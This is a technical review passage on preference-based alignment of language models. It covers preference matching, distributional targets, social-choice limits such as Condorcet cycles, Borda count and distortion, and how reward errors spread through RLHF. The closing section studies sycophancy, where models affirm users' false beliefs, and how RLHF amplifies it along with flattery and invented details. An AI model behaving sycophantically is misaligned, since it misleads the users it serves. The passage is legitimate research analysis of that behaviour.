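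To exclude senseless text, Xiao and colleagues proposed conditional preference matching, which divides the possible answers into a sensible set and the rest. Sensible answers get the usual −log π, while the others get −log(π/ε) with a very small ε. At the optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to exp(r) if it is sensible and to ε exp(r) if it is not. The policy therefore matches the reward model within the sensible set, and the probability of everything outside it vanishes as ε approaches zero.

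The practical version counts an answer as sensible if π_ref(y | x), its probability under the reference model, is at least some threshold. For all other answers, it sets ε to π_ref(y | x), which gives the standard KL penalty at β = 1.

The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which are far too high for the probability of a whole answer. A 100-token answer with a perplexity of 5 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so no answer of that length would qualify and the method would reduce to standard RLHF. But the results differed from those of standard RLHF, which suggests that the code applied the threshold to each token.

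If so, the theorem doesn't describe the trained models. When the threshold applies to individual tokens, an answer's weight at the optimum is exp(r) times the product of the reference probabilities of its below-threshold tokens. An answer with two below-threshold tokens, each with a reference probability of 0.05, would get 1/400 of the weight of an equally rewarded answer with none.

### What the matching experiments measured

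Xiao and colleagues evaluated the models with a "preference matching divergence", which is zero for a perfect match. For each test prompt, they had the trained model write two answers. They rescaled the model's probabilities for these answers to sum to one, then computed their KL divergence from the shares the reward model gives the same answers.

In the paper's main results, divergence falls from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B with β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B with β = 0.1. In these experiments, the reward is divided by β before training, so a smaller β widens the reward gaps. The table gives the lowest divergence among the three thresholds in each setting.

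| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Best conditional version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 19% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |

The conditional version does better in every row, but even its best score is far from a match. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to one of two answers and the reward model scores them equally, the divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, about the same as OPT's 0.68. At β = 1, the standard RLHF models had also barely moved from the reference model, with a reported divergence of 0.01 or less, so those rows come close to comparing conditional matching with no RLHF at all.

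Answer length is a more serious problem. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model's shares within a pair of sampled answers were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more spread out. They suggest that differences in length may be the cause, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. If a typical token has a probability of one half, an answer 50 tokens longer is about 10¹⁵ times less likely. This ratio is poor evidence of which opinions a model expresses, since a common opinion can be spread across many long answers that are each very improbable.

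The conditional versions wrote much longer answers, and many settings averaged 253 to 257 tokens, which looks like a length limit. If both answers in a pair reach the limit, they have the same length, so their probabilities should differ less. The divergence could then fall without any change in the opinions or suggestions.

Length also helps to explain a puzzling result. Matching is supposed to increase entropy, yet all 18 conditional runs had lower reported entropy than standard RLHF at the same β. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method may concentrate on answers above the threshold. The reported values, between 0.56 and 1.85, are far too small for whole answers of this length, so they must be averages per token. Multiplying them by the average length gives a rough figure for the whole answer. At β = 1:

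| Model and threshold | Length | Entropy per token | Approximate entropy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard RLHF | 108 | 1.05 | 113 |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.5 | 227 | 0.96 | 218 |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.3 | 254 | 0.79 | 201 |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.1 | 256 | 0.56 | 143 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard RLHF | 89 | 1.84 | 164 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.5 | 241 | 1.57 | 378 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.3 | 257 | 1.20 | 308 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | 256 | 0.60 | 154 |

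By this estimate, entropy per answer rose in five of these six conditional runs, while entropy per token fell in all six. The increases apparently came from longer answers. In their own experiments, Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy bonus by the answer's length so that a policy couldn't increase the bonus just by writing more.

No people took part in this evaluation. Prompts with a short list of possible answers would have avoided the problems of length and wording.

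### Alignment as estimating a target model

Xiao and colleagues take the reward model as given and correct the penalty. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from the human comparisons instead. It assumes an ideal language model, π*, and treats the comparisons as noisy evidence about that model's probabilities. Training is then a statistical estimation problem, and a good method produces a model that converges to π* as comparisons accumulate.

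The link between comparisons and the target is an assumption:

P(a preferred to b | x) = π*(a | x)^γ / (π*(a | x)^γ + π*(b | x)^γ)

This is a Bradley–Terry model with reward γ log π*, so π* is proportional to exp(r/γ), where r is the reward. Setting γ = 1 gives preference matching, and a smaller γ makes the target π* more concentrated than people's choices. If 70% of people prefer one of two answers, the target gives that answer 70% of the time at γ = 1, 84% at γ = 0.5 and 99.98% at γ = 0.1.

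Comparisons can't reveal γ, because they depend only on the product γ log π*. The paper treats γ as a setting the developer chooses, typically between 0 and 1, so its guarantees of convergence to π* hold only if the developer chooses γ correctly. With the wrong γ, more data would bring the policy closer to π* raised to some power, which could be much flatter or more concentrated than π* itself.

The paper derives three training objectives from the assumption:

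- Preference maximum likelihood estimation fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It minimises the average of −log σ(γ log(π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x))), which is the DPO loss without the reference model.
- Preference distillation trains a reward model first. It then trains the policy so that its implied chance of preferring one answer to another agrees with the reward model's.
- Reverse KL minimisation also trains a reward model, then uses reinforcement learning to maximise E[r(x, y)] + γ H(π). It is RLHF with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty.

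For each objective, the paper bounds the forward divergence KL(π* ‖ π) after n comparisons. Here |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, and |ℛ| is the number of reward models. Both are assumed finite. Leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level, the bounds are:

| Objective | Bound on the divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| Preference maximum likelihood | C_Π ln\|Π\| / (γ² n) |
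| Preference distillation | C_Π ln\|Π\| / (γ² n) |
| Reverse KL minimisation | ln\|Π\| / n + C_ℛ ln\|ℛ\| / (γ² n) |

All three fall in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many comparisons reduce the bound tenfold. Earlier analysis of a similar loss would have given a rate of only 1/√n.

The coverage coefficients C_Π and C_ℛ account for people comparing answers from an existing model rather than from the target. For any candidate policy, the squared reward error averaged over the target's answers is at most C_Π times its average over the compared answers, and C_Π is the smallest number for which this holds. If three drinks have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the comparison data and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 under the target, C_Π is at most 2, because the target gives no drink more than twice as often as the comparison data does. If water, which has probability 0.2 under the target, made up only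 one in 1,000 compared answers, C_Π could be as high as 200.

Reverse KL minimisation has the better bound because coverage affects only its reward model, which should be easier to learn than a policy. For example, if ln|Π| = 1,000, ln|ℛ| = 100, γ = 1 and both coefficients are 10, the bound is 10,000/n for maximum likelihood and 2,000/n for reverse KL. The paper offers this difference as a theoretical explanation for the common finding that RLHF outperforms DPO. The explanation is suggestive, but the method with the smaller upper bound doesn't necessarily have the smaller error.

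The omitted constants also make the guarantees useless for actual text. They grow exponentially with R, the limit on how far the log probability of any answer may lie from the average. If a policy gives even one of the 10¹¹² possible 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments a probability of 1%, R must be at least 127, and the constant in the maximum-likelihood bound is then above 10⁴⁴⁰. The paper acknowledges the exponential dependence and leaves improving it to future work. For now, the theorems show that the methods converge in principle, but the rate would be useful only for small sets of answers with similar probabilities.

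### Why RLHF does not converge to this target

Under the same assumption, standard RLHF converges to the wrong distribution. *Beyond RLHF* argues that this happens whether β stays fixed or shrinks to zero as data accumulate. A fixed β keeps the policy tied to the reference model, however much evidence there is against it. If β shrinks to zero, the policy ends up putting all its probability on the answer with the highest reward.

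A small simulation illustrates the problem, using 10 prompts with 10 possible answers each, γ = 0.5, and between 32 and 65,536 comparisons. Divergence from the target levels off above zero under RLHF, even with the best β for each amount of data, but keeps falling under reverse KL minimisation. The target and reference model are both close to uniform, so the absolute error is small. By a rough calculation from the settings, the reference model starts with a divergence of about 0.009 from the target, and RLHF would remove only about half of that even with unlimited data and the best β.

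In practice the paper restores a KL penalty, with weight β, alongside the entropy bonus, with weight γ. The optimum then belongs to the family that Slocum and colleagues studied, with an entropy weight of β + γ and an exponent of β/(β + γ) on the reference probability. Because this exponent is below one, it raises the relative weight of answers that the reference model rarely gives. When β equals γ, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million is treated as if that probability were one in a thousand, before rescaling.

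Whether standard RLHF is inconsistent depends on what human comparisons measure. *Beyond RLHF* assumes that they measure the target's probabilities. DPO's derivation implies that they measure how the target's probabilities should differ from the reference model's. If people are indifferent between two answers, the first assumption implies that the target should give both equally often, and the second implies that it should keep the reference model's odds between them. Standard RLHF converges to the right target if the second assumption is true and β is set correctly. The same comparisons fit both assumptions perfectly, so collecting more of them can't show which is true.

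Neither assumption seems right for every prompt. If people like a common word and a rare synonym equally, a model that keeps their ordinary frequencies will probably sound more natural than one that uses each half the time. But if people are evenly split on a matter of taste and the reference model strongly favours one side, there is little reason to preserve its odds.

Later work has defined the target in other ways. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) treats alignment as learning a distribution, and argues that convergence to a target policy is a stricter and more natural aim than maximising reward. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) calls the distribution of preferred answers in the data "true human preference", but this distribution differs from p_H. If people compare pairs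 of drinks drawn from the original reference model, they prefer coffee in 62% of the comparisons, tea in 31% and water in 7%. A method could converge perfectly to that distribution and remain close to the reference model, because people can only choose among the answers that the reference model produces.

### How the new objectives performed

*Beyond RLHF* compared each objective with its nearest existing method on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries against human-written ones. The REBEL method trains the policy to reproduce differences in reward.

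| Comparison | Win rate, Pythia-2.8B | Win rate, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO → maximum likelihood | 47.3% → 49.1% | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| REBEL → distillation | 71.0% → 73.8% | 82.5% → 83.9% |
| RLHF → reverse KL | 72.0% → 73.0% | 82.0% → 84.0% |

The new objective has the higher win rate in every comparison, though usually by a small margin. With 600 summaries, sampling error alone is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points for each win rate. In a general chat test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, maximum likelihood did much better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for length (53.2% against 44.7%) and about the same on MT-Bench. The maximum-likelihood method also had a KL penalty on newly sampled answers, which DPO lacked, so its advantage may have little to do with the preference assumption.

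These experiments measure the quality of the answers, not their frequencies. They also include a KL penalty, while the theorems set its weight to zero.

Çağatan and Akgün tested training without that penalty, on the same summarisation task and with models from the same family. They divided the entropy bonus by answer length, so it isn't exactly the one in the theorems. At a learning rate that worked well for KL-penalised training, models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all overoptimised, whatever the weight on entropy. Lower learning rates stabilised the smallest and largest models. But the smallest did just as well with no entropy bonus, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model didn't beat its starting point at any of the six entropy weights they tried.

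They attribute the difference to how each term responds when a policy drifts into unlikely text. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The entropy bonus also grows, but it encourages the drift because it rewards improbable answers more. Each configuration had only one run, so the odd result for the middle-sized model is uncertain. Still, the version of the objective with a guarantee seems to be the hardest to train. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) also lists unstable optimisation as a known drawback of entropy regularisation.

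### Where matching is the wrong aim

Xiao and colleagues require a model's output frequencies to match human preferences only for prompts with no single correct answer, where the response depends on personal opinions or preferences. They accept that many questions do have a correct answer, which a model should give as often as possible.

The restriction matters because a matching policy can turn small error rates in comparisons into large error rates in its outputs. Suppose people choose the correct answer over any given wrong one 95% of the time. The correct answer then has 19 times the weight of each wrong one. If there are 20 plausible wrong answers, a matching policy gives the correct one with probability 19/(19 + 20), or about 49%.

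But the entropy bonus has the same weight for every prompt, whether it asks for an opinion or a fact, and the experiments used a general dataset of conversations. Since the theory treats each prompt as a separate problem, a developer could use a weight of 1 for matters of opinion and a much smaller one for factual questions. The developer would need a reliable way to tell them apart, and many answers contain both facts that should be right and examples or wording that could vary.

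Variety can help even when only one answer is correct. Slocum and colleagues let models make up to 128 attempts at mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, a model trained with more weight on entropy beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts and matched DPO's result with 84. This favours varying the method when answers can be checked, which is different from giving wrong answers in proportion to their popularity.

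Matching can also give fewer people their favourite on matters of taste. If the drink shares reflect firm individual preferences, a model that always suggests coffee gives 40% of people their favourite, while a matching model does so for 36% on average (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²). Xiao and colleagues motivate matching with the example of a restaurant chain that wants to know whether customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain would learn very little about the split from one sampled answer, and a model that stated the percentages would be more useful. The case for matching is stronger when a model answers the same question for millions of people and the overall mix matters, or when researchers sample it repeatedly to simulate a survey.

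The reason people disagree also matters. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, their training dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If all raters had the same preferences and disagreed only by mistake, each would choose the worse answer about 24% of the time. A policy that matched their choices between two answers would give the worse one at the same rate, although nobody wanted it. If the disagreement instead reflected different preferences, the same policy would represent a minority of about a quarter of the population.

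## Whether people who disagree have one preference distribution

Distributional consistency and preference matching both assume that a single reward function, and so a single p_H, describes everyone who supplies comparisons. If people differ, this assumption can fail even when each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose half of a population prefers coffee to tea with odds of 3:1, tea to water with odds of 3:1, and therefore coffee to water with odds of 9:1, while the other half is indifferent among the three. Overall, coffee beats tea in 62.5% of comparisons, and tea beats water in 62.5%. A single reward function that matched both rates would have coffee beating water 73.5% of the time, but the actual figure is 70%.

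That error is small enough to ignore. Other kinds of disagreement do more damage.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose three people rank the drinks as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | Coffee | Tea | Water |
| Person B | Tea | Water | Coffee |
| Person C | Water | Coffee | Tea |

Coffee beats tea by two votes to one, tea beats water by two to one, and water beats coffee by two to one. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

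*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) considers reward models that only have to score one answer above another whenever most people prefer it, however large or small the majority. It proves that, if no pair is tied, such a reward model exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. As noted earlier, no scores can represent a cycle. Without a cycle, one can start at any answer, move to an answer that beats it, and repeat. The path never returns to an earlier answer, so it must end at one that beats all the others. That answer gets the highest score, and the same procedure ranks the rest.

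In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings of three answers contain a cycle. For more answers, they assume that at least three labellers each draw a ranking at random. Rankings are either all equally likely or follow the Luce model, in which a labeller picks a top answer with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of at least one cycle among n answers is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it quickly approaches one as n grows.

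This is weaker evidence against reward models than it looks. In the Luce model, a random labeller ranks y above y′ with probability equal to y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward function can therefore describe the preferences of the population behind the panel exactly. The cycles arise because the number of labellers is fixed while the number of answers grows. If the set of answers were fixed and their weights were unequal, the cycles would disappear as the panel grew. A single cycle among three nearly equivalent answers would also satisfy the theorem. Liu and colleagues note that cycles occur in real data, but their theorem doesn't establish how common they are in large populations.

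A cycle also doesn't necessarily make the output frequencies wrong. For the three people above, the best-fitting reward model scores all the drinks equally. It wrongly predicts an even split in every pair, but a policy that matched it would suggest each drink a third of the time, which is the share of people who like that drink best.

### What a reward model learns from people who differ

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is judging or which criterion they are applying. They prove that when people compare all pairs equally often, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the other answers. This is equivalent to a voting rule that gives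 candidates points for their place in each ranking.

The result follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero. For every answer y, the fitted rewards must satisfy

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ P(y preferred to y′)

where both sums run over the other answers. The model's predicted wins for each answer must equal its actual wins. Including y itself adds one half to both sides and makes the left side the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher reward always goes with a higher Borda count.

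Their motivating example is a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of the users who give feedback have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose 80% of users have high incomes, utilities run from 0 to 1, and everyone always chooses the answer they find more useful.

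| Answer about | Utility, high-income | Utility, low-income | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarships | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Savings plans | 0.55 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pell Grants | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0 |

The answer about Pell Grants has the highest average utility but the lowest reward. Low-income students gain a great deal from it and the others lose little, but a comparison records only which answer someone preferred, not how strongly.

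The example also shows a problem with preference matching, which Xiao and colleagues define relative to the reward model. A policy that matched these rewards perfectly would discuss scholarships 82% of the time, savings plans 12% and Pell Grants 6%. But 80% of students like the scholarship answer best, 20% like the Pell Grant answer best, and none like the savings plan answer best. So even a policy that perfectly matches the best-fitting reward model can underrepresent a minority by a factor of three, and give an answer that is nobody's favourite twice as often as the minority's favourite.

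More comparisons wouldn't help. If Pell Grants were worth only 0.30 to low-income students, nobody's choices would change, but the average utility of Pell Grants would fall to 0.46 and scholarships would become the best answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons for every population, however many comparisons there are. The Borda ranking does agree with average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, and a mild technical condition holds. That assumption might be reasonable for careless mistakes, but the deviations in this example aren't independent, because the students who value Pell Grants more than average also value the other two answers less than average.

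It is less clear whether this is a defect. Borda count replaces each person's utilities with something close to ranks, so it gives less weight to extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a system catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also looked for hidden context in HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two without labels. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One version of their model did so 32% of the time when it used average scores and 13% when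 it used pessimistic ones, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This is good evidence that a single score can conceal a conflict between two known criteria, but the experiment didn't test whether disagreement between groups of people looks the same.

### Majority winners and Smith consistency

Borda count can also rank an option above one that a majority prefers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, retold here with drinks, two people rank coffee first, tea second and water third, while three rank water first, coffee second and tea third. Water beats each of the others three votes to two. Coffee beats tea five to nothing and loses to water by only one vote, so its Borda count is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for water. A model trained by RLHF with a vanishing KL penalty therefore always suggests coffee.

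The three water drinkers could prevent this by pretending to prefer tea to coffee. Coffee's count would drop to 0.4, and water would win. Annotators who understand the system therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Nash learning, in which policies compete to win comparisons, always picks water here. More generally, it is Smith consistent, meaning that it only gives answers from the Smith set. This is the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group by a majority. When one answer beats all the others, the set contains only that answer. For the three people with circular majorities, it contains all three drinks, and if everyone ranked vinegar last, vinegar would be outside the set.

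In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi and colleagues ask what else the policies could compete for besides the win rate t. They consider any payoff Ψ(t) that is continuous at one half, and prove that the method is Smith consistent exactly when

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2

In other words, a win must add as much as the mirror-image defeat subtracts, and a loss must count for less than a draw. The win rate itself and the log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), both meet these conditions. The log-odds reproduces the standard RLHF objective without its penalty when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Some learned preference models give probabilities for "y beats y′" and "y′ beats y" that don't add up to one, which can break the first condition.

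Any payoff that meets both conditions also makes the policy vary its answers when the Smith set has more than one member. This preserves some diversity, but the frequency of each answer need not match the share of people who like it best. Suppose 25% of people share person A's ranking, 40% person B's and 35% person C's. Coffee then beats tea with 60% of the vote, tea beats water with 65%, and water beats coffee with 75%. Nash learning gives coffee 30% of the answers, tea 50% and water 20%, because this is the only mix that no single drink beats on average. Water therefore gets 20% of the answers even though it is the favourite of 35% of people.

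Smith consistency and preference matching conflict when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model without ties. A majority then prefers one answer to each of the others, so Smith consistency requires the policy to give that answer every time. Preference matching instead requires the policy to give every answer with a probability equal to its share of people's preferences.

Giving up Smith consistency isn't enough to achieve matching in this kind of game. The impossibility theorem of Shi and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, covers every payoff that is a smooth function of the ratio between two answers' target probabilities, with a fixed payoff for a draw. A payoff that depends on the total number of possible answers can achieve matching, but nobody knows that number for text. The theorem also applies only to games without a penalty or bonus. In ordinary RLHF, an entropy bonus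 achieves matching, at least in theory, so the limit applies to this family of games and not to alignment as a whole.

### How much average utility the methods can lose

Comparisons can't identify the answer with the highest average utility, so *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far short the trained policy can fall. It defines "distortion" as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half of the achievable average utility. When a KL limit keeps the trained policy near the reference model, the comparison is with the best policy under the same limit.

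In their model, each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(s(u(y) − u(y′))). The number s measures how strongly choices depend on utilities. They call it β, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight. At s = 5, a user picks an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. The bounds below assume unlimited comparisons and use D = (s/2)(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)), which is close to s/2 when s is large.

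| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s for large s, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with s |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least D | At least D |

At s = 5, D is about 2.5 and D² is about 6.4. DPO has the same bounds as RLHF because the analysis treats each prompt separately and lets the policy take any distribution. The analysis therefore leaves out differences between the two methods that arise when networks have limited capacity.

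The bound for all methods comes from a population whose comparisons carry no information. With s = 5, about 20% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 80% give the special answer 0 and all the others 0.1. People then split evenly on every pair, because the logistic curve flattens out and discounts the minority's strong preference. But the special answer has an average utility of 0.20, and the others only 0.08. With many answers, no method can do much better than guess which one is special.

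The exponential bound for RLHF also requires that annotators mostly see answers the policy can hardly ever give. Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c, and nearly all comparisons involve c. At s = 5, let 97.5% of people assign a, b and c utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 2.5% assign 1 to b and 0 to a and c. Both a and b usually lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does because of the 2.5% who value only b, so b gets the higher reward. If the reference model almost never produces c, a KL limit leaves the policy to choose between a and b. RLHF chooses b, whose average utility is 0.025, over a, whose average utility is 0.195. Nash learning avoids this because it compares a and b directly.

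The later paper *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, suggests that this problem comes more from data collection than from RLHF. It analyses RLHF with clipped rewards and finds that, in a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly as s × B, where B is a bound on the log ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. If the two distributions are the same, distortion is at most proportional to s, which is the best possible up to a constant. A developer who collects comparisons of the reference model's own answers should therefore avoid the exponential loss, although a loss of order s remains.

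### What a model should do with disagreement

One view is that a model should reproduce the population's shares of preferences rather than maximize average utility. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues for this with an example of two groups that are almost the same size. In the paper's setting, RLHF and Nash learning both give only the larger group's preferred answer, so if a few people change their minds, both can switch completely to the other answer. A proportional policy would barely change, and it would still give the smaller group's answer about half the time.

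Proportionality can also remove the incentive to lie about preferences. Suppose a policy picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer. Each answer then appears with a frequency equal to the share of people who rank it first. Nobody can gain by naming a false favourite, because a person's report matters only when the policy picks them. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of a rule that people can't manipulate.

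Pairwise comparisons don't reveal these shares. Suppose half of people rank coffee first, tea second and water third, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Tea is nobody's favourite in the first population and a third of people's favourite in the second, but if each person makes only one comparison, the two datasets look identical. This seems to me the most serious problem for the idea of a single p_H estimated from pooled comparisons. To reproduce first choices, developers would have to ask for them, or at least record several comparisons from each person.

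In the first of those populations, a compromise may be better than reproducing first choices. If everyone values their favourite drink at 1, tea at 0.8 and their least favourite at 0, always suggesting tea gives an average utility of 0.8. Suggesting drinks in proportion to first choices gives only 0.5, because half of the suggestions go to people who like that drink least. But people would make the same comparisons if they all valued tea at 0.2, and always suggesting tea would then be the worst policy. Judging whether a compromise is better therefore requires knowing how strongly people feel. On disputed moral or political questions, a compromise may also satisfy nobody, and a developer might prefer to specify a mix of perspectives directly.

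Adapting to the user avoids much of this trade-off. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe two equally common types of user, each valuing a different one of two answers. Any fixed distribution yields an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that recognises the types yields 1. Such a policy still gives each answer half the time, matching the population's shares, but every user gets the answer they want.

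Their algorithm learns from one comparison per user and adapts to groups that developers specify in advance. Because the groups may overlap, 20 of them can produce over a million combinations of memberships, far too many to train on separately. The algorithm instead learns one policy whose distortion, for every group at once, approaches a bound no worse than D. The number of comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group that makes up 1% of users requires about 100 times as many in total as a group that includes everyone.

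Brodkey and colleagues tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got roughly 93% of the utility of its best fixed policy instead of 78%. The experiment didn't test whether the policy's frequencies matched the population's shares, and choosing among four coffees is much easier than writing text.

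Adaptation helps only to the extent that group membership predicts what users want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it predicts nothing, the worst-case bound is no better than for a fixed policy. Adaptation also requires the model to know something about its users, who may not want to be treated as typical members of a group. It suits matters of taste, such as coffee, better than questions of fact, where a model that adapted to each user's preferences could confirm their misconceptions.

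## How errors in the reward change the outputs

A sycophantic model affirms a user's beliefs even when they are false. RLHF can make a model more sycophantic if its reward model scores agreement slightly higher than correction. It can also increase length, flattery, invented details, familiar wording that raters seem to like, or any other trait that the reward model overvalues. For the tilted distribution, a short formula gives the rate at which such a trait becomes more common.

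### How fast a trait spreads

Let g(y) measure some trait of an answer y. It could be the answer's length, or it could be 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Write λ for 1/β, so that λ = 0 gives the reference model and λ grows as the penalty weakens. For a single prompt, the logarithm of the tilted distribution is

log π_λ(y) = log π_ref(y) + λ r(y) − log Z(λ)

The derivative of log Z(λ) is the policy's current average reward, E_λ[r], so each answer's log probability changes at the rate r(y) − E_λ[r]. Multiplying this rate by π_λ(y) g(y) and summing over all answers gives

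dE_λ[g]/dλ = E_λ[g (r − E_λ[r])] = Cov_λ(g, r)

As the penalty weakens, the average value of any trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the reward among the policy's current answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this identity in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and use it to explain why sycophancy grows. If the trait is the reward itself, the covariance is the reward's variance, which is the growth rate of average reward given earlier.

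Suppose that 40% of the reference model's answers to a prompt agree with the user's false belief, and that agreement earns 0.5 more reward, with everything else equal. The covariance between agreement and reward starts at 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, so the share of agreeing answers at first rises by about 0.12 per unit of 1/β. At β = 1, the share is 52%. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of agreement by e⁵ ≈ 148, from 2:3 to about 99:1, so about 99% of answers agree.

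In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer in only 62% of comparisons. The reward model in this example could match the raters' preferences exactly. The error would then come from treating those preferences as a measure of quality, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove it.

### Sycophancy

At λ = 0, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the share of agreeing answers and the gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. With a strong enough penalty, training therefore increases sycophancy if the gap is positive and reduces it if the gap is negative.

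As the penalty weakens, the highest rewards start to matter more than the averages. The total change from the reference model is

E_λ[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

and the exponential gives most weight to the top scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the effect. To put numbers on it, suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while correcting answers earn 0 except for one in a hundred, which earns 5. The averages of 1 and 0.05 favour agreement. Starting from 40%, agreement rises to 50% at β = 2, but it is back to 42% at β = 1 and down to 2% at β = 0.5, because a few highly rated corrections now dominate.

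Shapira and colleagues also suggest that training has little to amplify when the reference model is confident and hardly ever endorses the false belief. This holds only while the penalty is strong. If the reference model agrees with the false belief 1% of the time and agreement earns 0.5 more reward, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 agrees 60% of the time.

With unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. This gap can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. For example, if 95% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time and the other 5% win once in 10,000 comparisons, agreeing answers win 57% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.08 lower than that of corrections.

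Raters might favour agreement because it sounds supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared misconceptions matter much, reward models should favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This would be fairly easy to test by having the prompts' writers and other people rate the same pairs of answers.

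The experiments used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model followed instructions to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters scored them. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The overall effect of training depends on the size of the score gaps as well as how many favour agreement. Some of the gap may reflect style, since the instruction to agree could have made answers more encouraging or less hedged.

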